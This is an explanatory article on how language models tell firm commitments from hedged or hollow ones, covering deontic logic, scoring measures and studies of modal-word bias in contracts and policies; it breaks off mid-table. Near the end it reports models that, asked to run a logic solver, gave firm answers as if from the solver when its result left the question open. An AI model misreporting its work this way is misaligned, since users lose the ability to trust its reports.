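# How well language models tell firm commitments from aspirational language

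## What makes a commitment firm, and how a model's reading is scored

A commitment is a statement in which an author says what it will do or regularly does. Governments and companies publish commitments in treaties, contracts, climate reports and, more recently, safety frameworks, in which AI companies describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. These statements vary in strength. "We will publish the test results by 1 March" is a firm commitment because its wording leaves the company no discretion over whether to act. "We aspire to be the most transparent company in our industry" is an aspirational statement because it names a goal without promising to reach it or take any step towards it. A hollow commitment, such as "We will take appropriate steps to ensure transparency", reads as a promise, but nobody could easily show that its author had broken it.

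It has long been slow work for lawyers, auditors and researchers to find the promises in such documents and check whether they were kept. Many of them now give part of this work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can sort thousands of sentences in the time a person needs for a few pages. Judging how well the models do this requires a definition of "firm" and an understanding of what their reported scores measure.

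### Firm wording and legal force

People call a commitment "binding" either because its wording leaves no choice about whether to act or because somebody can enforce it. A commitment can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, a company can unequivocally promise on its website to publish a report by 1 March without giving anyone a right to sue if it doesn't. A supply contract can require only "reasonable efforts", yet a court may still hold the supplier to them.

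On the last day of the Paris climate conference in December 2015, a dispute over one modal word held up the agreement. (Modal words, such as "must", "shall", "should" and "may", signal duty, permission or likelihood.) Lederman (2015) describes the dispute in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*. Under Article 4.4 of the supposedly final draft, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Tired staff had reportedly put in "shall" by mistake. The American delegates apparently thought that "shall" would create a duty under international law, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or of majorities in both houses of Congress, and they had no prospect of getting either. John Kerry, the Secretary of State, said the United States would not support the agreement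 unless the word was changed. The conference gave way, and the adopted text, the *Paris Agreement* of the UNFCCC (the United Nations climate convention), has "should".

"Shall" had this power only because the Paris Agreement is a treaty. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, points out that the same verb created no legal obligation in the Copenhagen Accord, an earlier political deal on climate. He counts a norm as legally binding if it came out of a recognised law-making process, whether or not it can be enforced. Even specialists can confuse bindingness with enforcement. The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter had described the Paris Agreement as "essentially a statement of good intentions", partly because it has no sanctions for non-compliance. For company documents, it is more useful to call a commitment legally binding only if a court or regulator can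 enforce it, whatever its wording.

Political scientists and lawyers draw finer distinctions. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is binding and precise but delegates little. The Vienna Convention that preceded it in 1985 was just as binding in form, but most of its substance was in general, even exhortatory, language. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights, was explicitly not binding but still fairly precise.

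The effect of vague wording depends on who has the authority to interpret it. The European Community's early competition rules were imprecise, but European courts and regulators had the authority to interpret them and built up a detailed body of law. Most international agreements have no such interpreter, and Abbott and colleagues observe that this leaves vague norms to be interpreted by "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern". The same applies to voluntary company pledges. A company that promises "rigorous" testing decides for itself what "rigorous" means if no outsider has the authority to do so.

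That is a reason to care about specificity, meaning whether a statement gives details, targets or actions that an outsider could check. Specificity is separate from how demanding the statement is. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example from the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, in which a rule to "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers normally do 50.

### Duty, permission and prohibition

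Linguists call the part of meaning that concerns duty, permission and prohibition deontic modality, and logicians have a compact notation for it. Mathur (2019), in *Literature Review*, a survey of formal languages for financial contracts, sets out the standard version. Let φ stand for an action, say "the company publishes the score", and let ¬ mean "not". Then:

- Oφ: the company is obliged to publish.
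- Pφ ⇔ ¬O¬φ: the company is permitted to publish exactly when it has no obligation not to.
- Fφ ⇔ O¬φ: publishing is forbidden exactly when the company is obliged not to publish.

So the operator O is enough to define the other two. Standard deontic logic, as the chapter *Deontic Logic* presents it, adds the axiom Oφ → ¬O¬φ, which means that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. A policy that both requires and forbids publishing the same score violates this axiom, and no company could comply with such a policy.

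The notation leaves out much of what a reader of promises needs. It has a single O, with no room for the difference between "must" and "should", although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists "must" and "ought" as separate notions. Real documents spread over a whole scale of obligation strength, from "must" or "will" through "aim to" down to "may" or "consider". The basic notation also cannot express deadlines or conditions. Mathur reviews a richer form, which Boulmakoul and Sallé proposed for contracts and which, without its label, looks like this:

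f ↦ D<sub>i,j</sub>(a < T)

When condition f holds, party i is obliged (or permitted, or forbidden, depending on D) towards party j to do a before time T. Another definition in the same survey ties duty to punishment: Oφ ⇔ (¬φ ⇒ S), where S is a sanction. An action is then obligatory only if failing to do it brings a penalty. This is too strict for judging wording, and it would exclude most voluntary pledges because they carry no penalty.

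Translating English into any of these formulas is harder than matching words to operators, because modal words have more than one meaning. "The model must have seen these questions during training" is an inference, not a duty. "The evaluation should take two weeks" is an estimate. "Researchers may apply for access" grants a permission, but "the model may give wrong answers" is a warning about likelihood. "Will" is the hardest to interpret because it is the ordinary way to make a promise, as in "we will publish the score", but can also express a forecast, as in "demand for computing power will grow".

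A sentence can also impose a duty on someone other than its grammatical subject. Under Article 17(1) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a person "shall have the right to obtain" the erasure of personal data, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data. *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) notes that some clauses create requirements without any explicit word of duty. A person or language model that looks for "must" and "shall" will therefore pick out some sentences that oblige nobody and miss some that impose a duty.

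### How a promise becomes hollow

Boulmakoul and Sallé's formula works as a checklist because a drafter can weaken a promise at every position in it. Adding the sanction to the formula gives eight common ways to weaken a promise. Abbott and colleagues give treaty examples of most of them.

- A weak modal word. The International Monetary Fund's founding articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.
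- A vague action. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards".
- An undefined threshold. Commercial treaties typically require states to avoid "unreasonable" regulations.
- A discretion clause. Under Article 7.9 of the Paris Agreement each party "shall, as appropriate, engage in adaptation planning processes".
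- An escape condition. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.
- A missing actor. "Support shall be provided to developing country Parties", in Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement, does not specify by whom. Bodansky reads it as a general obligation of the whole regime that binds no individual state.
- A missing deadline. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires steps towards "achieving progressively" the full realisation of those rights.
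- A missing consequence. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can take up the case of a state that has submitted no climate plan, but, as Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations in the Paris Agreement*, explains, it must act in a "non-punitive" way and may not examine what a plan contains.

Few of these weaknesses defeat a commitment on their own. A hedge, meaning a word or clause that weakens a statement, may leave the main duty in place. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that Article 7.9 imposes a legal duty to plan for adaptation despite the words "as appropriate", which give states latitude only over the measures. The European Convention on Human Rights also has escape conditions, but they are drafted quite precisely and a court supervises their use, whereas under the arms control clause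 the withdrawing state judges for itself. A promise that lacks a consequence for breach is not hollow in the strict sense, because outsiders can still prove the breach, even if they cannot do much about it.

In combination the effect is far larger. Take an invented pledge from an AI company:

"Before each release, our safety team will run the 200-question Orchid test on the model and withhold the model if it answers more than 50 questions correctly. The team will publish the score within 30 days. If the team misses that deadline, we will suspend the model until the score is public."

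An outsider could show in several ways that this company had broken its pledge. The table weakens the pledge one element at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | New wording | What an outsider could still show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the consequence | The last sentence disappears | That the score is late, though nothing follows from it |
| Remove the deadline | "The team will publish the score." | That the team has not published yet |
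| Blur the threshold | "...will withhold the model if it shows dangerous capability." | That the company released a model with a high score, but not that the score was too high |
| Blur the action | "...our safety team will assess the model... The team will share its findings." | That the team made no assessment of any kind |
| Remove the actor | "...the model will be assessed... Findings will be shared." | That nobody at all assessed the model |
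| Add a discretion clause | "...will be assessed where appropriate..." | Very little, since the company can reply that no assessment was appropriate |
| Add an escape condition | "...unless market conditions require otherwise." | Nothing useful about withholding, since the company judges the market conditions |

The passage now reads, "Before each release, the model will be assessed where appropriate, and will be withheld if it shows dangerous capability, unless market conditions require otherwise. Findings will be shared." It still sounds like a promise, and it uses the word "will" three times, as it did after the first change.

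If only the modal word in the original pledge changed, so that the team "aims to" run the Orchid test and "aims to" publish the score within 30 days, the wording would no longer be firm, because it would leave the company free not to act. But an outsider could still check exactly which aims the company had met. This version is arguably more useful to anyone monitoring the company than the emptied version with its three "wills", yet a search for strong modal words would rank the emptied version higher.

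### Gold labels, precision and recall

Researchers score a model's reading by comparing it with gold labels, the reference answers, which usually come from human annotators. For Nair and Anish, six requirements engineers (people who turn needs and rules into specifications for software) labelled 398 clauses of the GDPR and 574 of the EU AI Act according to whether each implied something that a software system must do. Nair and Anish then tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same task zero-shot, meaning with instructions but no further training on labelled examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.82 on the GDPR and 0.78 on the AI Act.

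Such a score measures only how well a model answers the question behind the labels. Nair and Anish distinguish their question, whether a clause implies a software requirement, from whether it creates a legal duty, because a clause can oblige an organisation to do something without implying anything for its software. A model's 0.82 on software requirements therefore doesn't measure how well it finds legal duties, let alone how well it spots hollow ones.

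The score is a form of F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose annotators label 400 sentences from company reports and find 40 hollow. A model correctly flags 80% of the hollow sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the other 360.

| | Hollow | Not hollow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 324 | 332 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Recall is the share of hollow sentences that the model flagged, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, here 32 of 68, or 47%. This statistical term is unrelated to the precision of a rule. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the model wrongly flags only one in ten of the sentences that aren't hollow, because those sentences outnumber the hollow ones nine to one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to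 0.59. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

Accuracy alone would hide the problem. The model classifies 356 of the 400 sentences correctly, or 89%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Averaging can also hide it. Nair and Anish report macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each category. In the invented example, the "not hollow" category has an F1 of 0.94, so the macro-average is 0.76, which looks respectable even though most of the flags are wrong.

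Precision also depends on how common hollow sentences are in the material. If 200 of the 400 sentences had been hollow, the same model would have flagged 180 sentences, 160 of them correctly, for a precision of 89%. Researchers often build test sets with extra examples of the rare category, and the precision measured on such a set will drop on a real annual report, where hollow promises are scarcer.

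Whether 47% is good enough depends on the use. It works well for an analyst, who can read the 68 flagged sentences instead of all 400 and find four-fifths of the hollow ones with about a sixth of the reading. But a campaign group that published the 68 as a list of empty promises would be wrong about 36 of them.

### When the annotators disagree

All of these measures treat the gold labels as correct. The usual check on the labels is to have two or more people code the same sentences independently and then to compute Krippendorff's alpha, which measures their agreement after allowing for chance:

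α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one category is rare. Say two coders each mark 40 of the 400 sentences as hollow, but only 20 sentences are on both lists. They disagree on 40 sentences, or 10% of the total. If each had marked 40 sentences at random, they would have disagreed on about 18%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.45, even though the coders agree on 90% of the sentences.

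A low alpha may mean that the coders were careless or that the text supports more than one competent reading. Under Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, each country's successive climate plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last one. The International Court of Justice read this "will" as prescriptive. Rajamani, an international lawyer who had acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the same proceedings, finds the reasoning weak. She points out that eleven of the nineteen paragraphs of Article 4 use "shall", that the negotiators chose their verbs deliberately, and that "will" signals a prediction elsewhere in the article. She would read Article 4.3 as a prediction with a strong expectation attached, short of a mandate. Readings of Article 4.2 have also differed. It says that parties "shall pursue" domestic measures to cut emissions, which Bodansky thought in 2016 was arguably a collective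 duty, but the Court has since held that the duty falls on each state individually. If legal experts can disagree about such wording after years of argument, two annotators with a short codebook will too, and a model marked wrong on such a sentence may have given a reading that an expert would defend.

High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their labels are correct. Two coders who follow the rule that "shall" always marks a firm commitment will reach an alpha of 1. Both will label "Support shall be provided" as firm, though on Bodansky's reading no particular state could break it. A model that correctly labeled the sentence as not firm because it names no actor would be marked wrong.

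## Sentences with and without "must": how far models rely on modal words

A language model may judge commitments by their modal words alone, even without being told to. Researchers can test for this by adding a modal word to a sentence, or removing one, and checking whether the model's answer changes. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) ran this test on seven models in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. The title refers to a model's tendency to judge that a sentence expresses an obligation because it contains a word such as "must", even where people see no obligation.

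### Duties and everyday scenarios

Park and colleagues took two sets of sentences from earlier research on moral judgment. One describes duties that come with a role, such as a laboratory technician keeping samples sealed until testing. The other describes everyday scenarios with no particular duty, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run." The researchers used GPT-4 to produce versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", so that the technician "should keep" the samples sealed and the parent "ought to put" extra powder in the shake. Each set had 445 sentences per version, although the paper's appendix gives 440 for the everyday scenarios.

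The instruction was to judge whether each sentence "is deontic by considering its context and semantic meaning" and to answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. The test covered seven models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and five open models. The table shows how often each of six of them answered 1. The negated sentences contain forms such as "must not".

| Model | Duties, no modal word | Duties, modal word | Duties, negated | Everyday, no modal word | Everyday, modal word | Everyday, negated |
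|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 89% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 99% | 87% | 4% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% | 70% | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 100% | 86% | 1% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen2 7B | 39% | 97% | 82% | 2% | 88% | 92% |

GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday scenarios as deontic when they had no modal word and 98% when they had one. It recognised only 6% of the duties when they had no modal word. Excluding the negated forms, a program that only searched for the four modal words would have given the same answer as GPT-4o about 97% of the time. If every duty should count as deontic and no everyday scenario should, GPT-4o was right in 51% of cases, about the same as random guessing.

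By that measure the smaller Llama did best, at 86%, because it accepted nearly all the duties without a modal word and rejected almost half of the everyday scenarios that had one. Its score may not reflect more careful reading, because the duties come with a line of context about the speaker's role and the everyday scenarios don't. A model could score well by answering 1 whenever that line was present.

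Modal words influence people too. Park and colleagues asked 100 university-educated participants to rate how strongly a sentence implied an obligation. Each participant saw five sentences, once with "must" and once without. The table gives the average ratings, where 5 means a clear obligation.

| | Duties, no modal word | Duties, modal word | Everyday, no modal word | Everyday, modal word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
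| People | 3.11 | 4.17 | 1.90 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

The paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 5 in one place and from 1 to 5 in another, so the low scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, adding "must" raised GPT-4o's ratings far more than people's: by 4.65 points for duties and 4.80 for everyday scenarios, compared with 1.06 and 1.43. People disagreed a good deal about everyday scenarios with "must", while GPT-4o's ratings hardly varied. But people are a somewhat imperfect standard of careful reading, because on average they rated trivial everyday scenarios with "must" (3.33) as more obligatory than real duties without it (3.11).

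### Two errors in a document monitor

If an analyst uses a model with this bias to extract the firm commitments from a company's safety framework, the first error to expect is that the model mistakes an empty "must" for a duty. It would list "We must never lose sight of our responsibility to society" as a firm commitment, although nobody could show that the company had broken it.

The second error is missing a duty. "Before each release, our safety team runs the Orchid test and publishes the score within 30 days" has no modal word. Companies often describe their practices in the present tense like this, and an outsider could check the sentence as easily as a version with "will". Regulations also contain duties without modal words. A model that behaved as GPT-4o did on the technician's duties would leave out most such sentences.

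The two errors are most harmful when they occur together as the analyst compares successive versions of a document. If a company replaced "we publish the score within 30 days" with "we must be transparent about our scores", the monitor could report that the company had added a commitment when it had actually dropped one.

Park and colleagues also replaced the modal words with weaker verbs such as "recommend", "suggest", "consider" and "encourage". The share of duties judged obligatory fell from 100% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 97% to 5% for Llama 3.1 70B. They take this as more evidence that models rely on surface wording. The result is partly good news for reading commitments, because the models at least distinguished strong words from weak ones, and "I encourage keeping samples sealed" does leave people free not to.

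### How much depends on the question

The experiment's instruction has a weakness in its use of the technical word "deontic". A linguist could fairly apply the word to "I must play with the boy's cars", since "must" expresses some pressure on the speaker to act, however trivial, and could say that "I keep samples sealed until testing" merely reports what somebody does. On this reading, nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were correct. The gold labels, which depend only on the collection each sentence came from, measure whether the behaviour is a real duty, not whether the sentence expresses one.

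The negated forms are weak evidence of bias for a similar reason. A prohibition is a duty not to act, so a model is right to call "must not" deontic.

Park and colleagues also asked whether the sentence "is an obligation". Modal words still made yes answers more common, so the odd word "deontic" cannot explain the whole effect. When they asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, every model's score rose when a modal word appeared. A stricter question made more difference. Asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and LG's Exaone answered yes for almost none of the everyday scenarios, with or without a modal word. The other models still answered yes more often when the sentence had one.

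GPT-4o could evidently disregard "must" when the question gave it a reason to. Anyone building a monitor should therefore ask about the property they care about, such as whether an outsider could show that the company had failed to act. Copying the strict question would be a mistake, because many real commitments have conditions or exceptions and so do not require compliance "in all cases".

The bias also weakened when the models had to do more than assign a label. In 110 further scenarios, someone had a duty that became hard to fulfil, such as a food bank volunteer who has a family emergency on the morning of a shift. The models had to decide whether the duty still held. Adding modal words changed their answers only slightly and in no consistent direction.

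### Labelled examples and reasoning

Showing the models a few labelled sentences first was the most successful remedy. For the everyday scenarios, these included "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" (an obligation) and "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" (not an obligation). The second example shows the model that a modal word can appear without an obligation.

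All the everyday scenarios in this test contained modal words, and without examples six models called 88% of them obligations on average. The average fell to 48% with one example of each kind, 41% with two of each, and 28% with two of each plus an instruction to explain the reasoning. The models differed widely. With examples and reasoning, Gemma fell from 98% to 12%, but GPT-4o-mini fell only from 84% to 51%. GPT-4o dropped from 62% to 8% with only one example of each kind. Its 62% without examples is puzzling given its 98% in the main experiment, and suggests that its answers shift with small changes in the set-up.

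Asking models to reason without giving them examples did not work reliably. GPT-4o-mini still labeled at least 94% of the everyday scenarios as obligations under three reasoning instructions, and several other models mostly failed to answer in a usable form.

The examples barely reduced the six models' recognition of real duties, which stayed at 95% on average. Exaone was an exception, falling from 99% to 44% once it had to reason. But these duties all contained modal words too, so the experiment shows only that examples help with the empty "must". Whether examples would help a model find a duty stated without a modal word remains untested. Missing such a duty may be the more serious error for anyone monitoring company documents, because nobody rereads the sentences a model leaves out.

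### From 2024 models to 2026 documents

The sentences in these experiments differ greatly from governance text. They are short, mostly in the first person, and about things like protein shakes. None of the four modal words is "will", the verb companies usually use to make promises. Prompt length may also matter, since the bias in everyday scenarios shrank as prompts grew longer for some models but not for others. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 all date from 2024. There appears to be no published repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, so the evidence on newer systems comes from tests of related abilities.

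Models have to distinguish "must" as a duty from "must" as an inference. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) examined how seven models represent the word internally in each sense. In isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, the small model GPT-2 got 99% of the duties right but only 8% of the inferences. In effect, it assumed the more common sense nearly every time, since "must" expresses a duty or a similar requirement in about 84% of its uses in mostly written American English. In recorded talk between mothers and children, GPT-2's accuracy on inferences rose from 26% to 75% when it also received the preceding utterances. The accuracy of Pythia, the largest model tested, rose from 58% to 77%. Pythia is old and has only 6.9 billion parameters, so these results are a weak guide to current systems. Giving a model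 the surrounding paragraph is still an easy precaution, because a sentence taken out of its document loses the words that show what "must" means.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether twelve more recent models act on a rule. Each model played a purchasing assistant choosing between cheap vendors and environmentally certified ones that cost nearly twice as much. When a note from the legal department said that a state regulation "requires" certified vendors, ten of the twelve models complied every time. A second version said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering purchases from uncertified vendors, and that Legal wanted staff to be aware. Qwen 3.5 Flash still complied every time, but compliance fell to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 83% to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash.

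Some models may have missed the duty here too. However, the second note never states what buyers have to do, so a model that chose a cheap vendor did not necessarily misread it. The model may also have understood the rule and put the savings first. The effect of changing a single verb is easier to interpret. Compliance by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed when the regulation "recommends" certified vendors rather than "expects" them. Those models treated a recommendation as optional, which is the ordinary meaning of the word.

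In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the strongest models for which there are relevant results. They planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards. One of the five groups of errors concerns modal strength, such as a "should" where the standard needs a "shall". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a recall of 0.52 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 0.50, compared with 0.83 for human reviewers. These figures cover all 25 types of error, and a model had to give the exact location and type of each, so they don't specifically measure how well models understand "shall". Wang and colleagues conclude that the models handle errors of structure and scope better than normative judgment. A system that split the work among specialised agents raised GPT-5.6's recall to 0.69. Part of that system is a plain scan for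 modal verbs, which is a reasonable use of keyword search when something else checks the results.

### Hedges and shades of obligation

A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how well models distinguish degrees of obligation. On average, adding "must" led the models Park and colleagues tested to treat 86% of everyday scenarios as obligations, compared with 79% for "should". A monitor that puts "must" and "should" in one category would miss changes like the one from "shall" to "should" in the Paris Agreement.

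The right ranking also depends on the type of document. *ReqSeek* (2026) summarises the convention in ISO 29148, an international standard for writing engineering requirements. "Shall" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, while "will" expresses only a fact, a future event or an intention. A model that applied this convention to a company's pledges would downgrade nearly all of them. The standard also requires the sentence to state something verifiable.

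Research on hedges has mostly dealt with likelihood, with mixed results. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick read sentences containing phrases such as "almost certain" or "unlikely" and estimated how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Its estimates followed a sensible order. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the reverse skill. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, received simulated predictions and chose a phrase for each on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the underlying numbers. They did worse still when describing how certain a prediction was.

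So a model may rank hedges well when it reads them and still use them badly when it writes. Neither experiment included "where appropriate" or "we aim to", which weaken a promise without making any claim about probability. Good results on "probably" may not extend to these phrases, since models can make mistakes even in the basic logic of obligation. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent in inferring permission from obligation.

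### When a model drafts the document

Language models now write policy text as well as read it, and they use the language of obligation differently from people. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted words such as "must", "should" and "have to" in human and machine text. In student essays, GPT-4o used them 25 times per 10,000 words and the students 53 times. In short stories, the figures were 8 for GPT-4o, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26 for people. The gap is widest for the more personal forms. Across news-style narratives and answers to questions, models used "have to" about a third as often as people, but "must" slightly more often. None of these texts is a governance document, and the models' overall rates fall within the range of published books, so the gap may be small in formal policy writing. Still, a company that starts using a model to draft its policies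 could end up with a different mix of modal words without intending to change its commitments. A monitor that relies on those words might then wrongly report that the commitments had changed.

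## Contracts and regulations: finding who owes what

In a lease or regulation, "shall" usually has legal effect, so the tendency Park and colleagues found, to see a duty wherever a modal word appears, does less harm there than in everyday sentences. It is harder to work out who owes what to whom, and a reader who finds every duty in a lease but assigns half of them to the wrong party has still misread it.

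### One "shall", two parties

LexDeMod, the best-known collection of contract sentences for this task, takes the problem seriously. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, built it from 7,092 sentences in 23 leases that companies had filed with the US financial regulator. Annotators labelled each sentence from the viewpoint of one named party. If a sentence mentioned both the tenant and the landlord, it appeared twice, once for each. One of the paper's own examples shows why:

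"Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord and may use the parking space."

| Viewpoint | "shall pay the rent" | "may use the parking space" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Obligation | Permission |
| Landlord | Entitlement | No label |

A lease clause saying the tenant "shall" pay rent gives the tenant a duty and the landlord an entitlement. A program that read every "shall" as a duty of whichever party it was asked about would wrongly label the landlord as owing rent.

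The annotators also marked the trigger, meaning the word or phrase that gives the sentence its force. "Shall" made up 45% of the marked triggers and appeared in obligations, entitlements and even sentences that deny a duty or a right. But the leases contained 383 different triggers, and nearly half of these were non-modal expressions such as "agrees" or "represents and warrants". These expressions accounted for a fifth of all the marked spans, which a search for modal words alone would miss.

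### What the 2022 scores measured

Sancheti and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) several language models on labelled examples from the leases. The best was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The table shows its F1 for each category next to the annotators' agreement.

| Category | Meaning for the party | Agreement (alpha) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
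| Obligation | Must have or do something | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Entitlement | Has a right to have or do something | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Permission | May have or do something | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Prohibition | Must not have or do something | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| No obligation | Need not have or do something | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| No entitlement | Has no right to have or do something | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| None | None of the above | 0.65 | 0.78 |

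The model did worst on prohibitions and missing entitlements, the two categories on which people agreed least. Sancheti and colleagues attribute this to the varied ways in which leases express negation, as in "neither lessor nor lessee may". Unreliable labels probably contributed too. The annotators were crowdworkers who had passed a ten-question test, and for most sentences only one of them supplied the label. For example, one annotator labeled a sentence as a prohibition on the landlord because it said "no further changes may be made" to some building plans without both parties' approval. Another annotator chose "none", and one of the researchers agreed with that choice.

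Hand-written rules that matched known triggers and their grammatical subjects had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.47. RoBERTa's average F1 across the categories was 0.78, and it fell to 0.58 when the researchers trained the model without telling it which party to consider. The average rose to 0.92 when they gave it the annotators' triggers along with the sentence, so most of the remaining errors came from failing to identify the triggers in long legal sentences.

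The model's skill also transferred only partly from leases to employment contracts, where its F1 was 0.48. Some of the drop came from unfamiliar names for the parties, since the model had been trained on "tenant" and "landlord" but not "employer". Training it with neutral labels in place of the names raised the score to 0.65.

### Newer models on contract language

There appears to be no published LexDeMod score for a leading model of 2026. The closest recent result is for a small model, Mistral 7B, which *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used to turn a university's policies into rules that a computer can check. In a zero-shot test, the model sorted the university's rules into obligations, permissions and prohibitions with an average F1 of 0.81. On 200 LexDeMod clauses, its average F1 was 0.37, and its F1 for permissions was 0.04.

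Kaewsawee and colleagues trace the collapse to one convention in lease drafting. Where a university would write "students may", lease drafters write "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model labeled such clauses obligations because they contain "shall". The same keyword bias thus appears in real contracts, where it leads the model to mistake a party's right for a duty.

The figure is not a fair measure of progress since 2022. Mistral 7B had no training on leases and is far weaker than current systems. PolicyKG also has no separate category for entitlements and gives each sentence one label, whereas LexDeMod can give the same sentence different labels for the tenant and the landlord. These differences may explain some of the drop. Still, the language model did not clearly outperform a simple word-counting classifier on either set of documents. That classifier, trained on labelled examples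 from each collection, scored 0.86 on the university's rules and 0.36 on the leases.

Researchers have tested larger models on a related task called entailment. The model reads a clause and a second statement, then decides whether the clause guarantees the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Does this contract oblige the supplier to delete our data?" is an entailment question.

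In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 610 such pairs based on real non-disclosure agreements. Under their strict standard, a clause entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the clause is. Given the annotation guidelines as instructions, the models scored as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of all pairs wrongly read as guaranteed when the clause left them open |
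|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. The models typically erred by reading more into the contract than it contained. This error accounted for over half of Claude's mistakes, while Claude made the opposite error, overlooking a guarantee, in only 2.5% of its answers.

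In one pair, the clause restricted the recipient to using information "for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement prohibited any use beyond the purposes stated in the agreement. Under the strict standard, the clause leaves the statement open, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Many lawyers would readily infer the statement from the clause, and the dataset's original labels often accepted such inferences. When the researchers relabelled the pairs, 71 moved from "guaranteed" to "open". Their two annotators agreed on 81% of pairs, and they too disagreed mostly about whether a clause guaranteed a statement or left it open.

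When the models over-read, they are partly reading as a lawyer would. But the strict standard is more useful for checking promises, because a company accused of breaking its word can dispute any assumption that the text doesn't state.

Wang and colleagues also had the models translate each pair into logical formulas before answering, which raised Claude's accuracy to 83%. Qwen and Llama improved a little, and the other two did not improve. The researchers told the models to classify each pair by running a solver, a program that works out mechanically what follows from a set of formulas. All five sometimes gave a firm answer, as if from the solver, when the solver's actual result left the question open. The rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS to 53% for Qwen. A model's conclusion may therefore not follow from the formulas in its answer.

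### The trouble with "will"

An older entailment experiment bears directly on company promises. Ichida and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*, trained a small neural network on general English and then gave it pairs of contract clauses that differed in their modal verb. Since a duty implies a permission, "shall deliver" should entail "may deliver", but not the reverse. The network's entailment scores, from 0 to 1, showed some grasp of this:

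| First clause | Second clause | First entails second | Second entails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier "shall deliver" the products | It "may deliver" them | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| A company "will retain" the originals | It "may retain" them | 0.59 | 0.91 |

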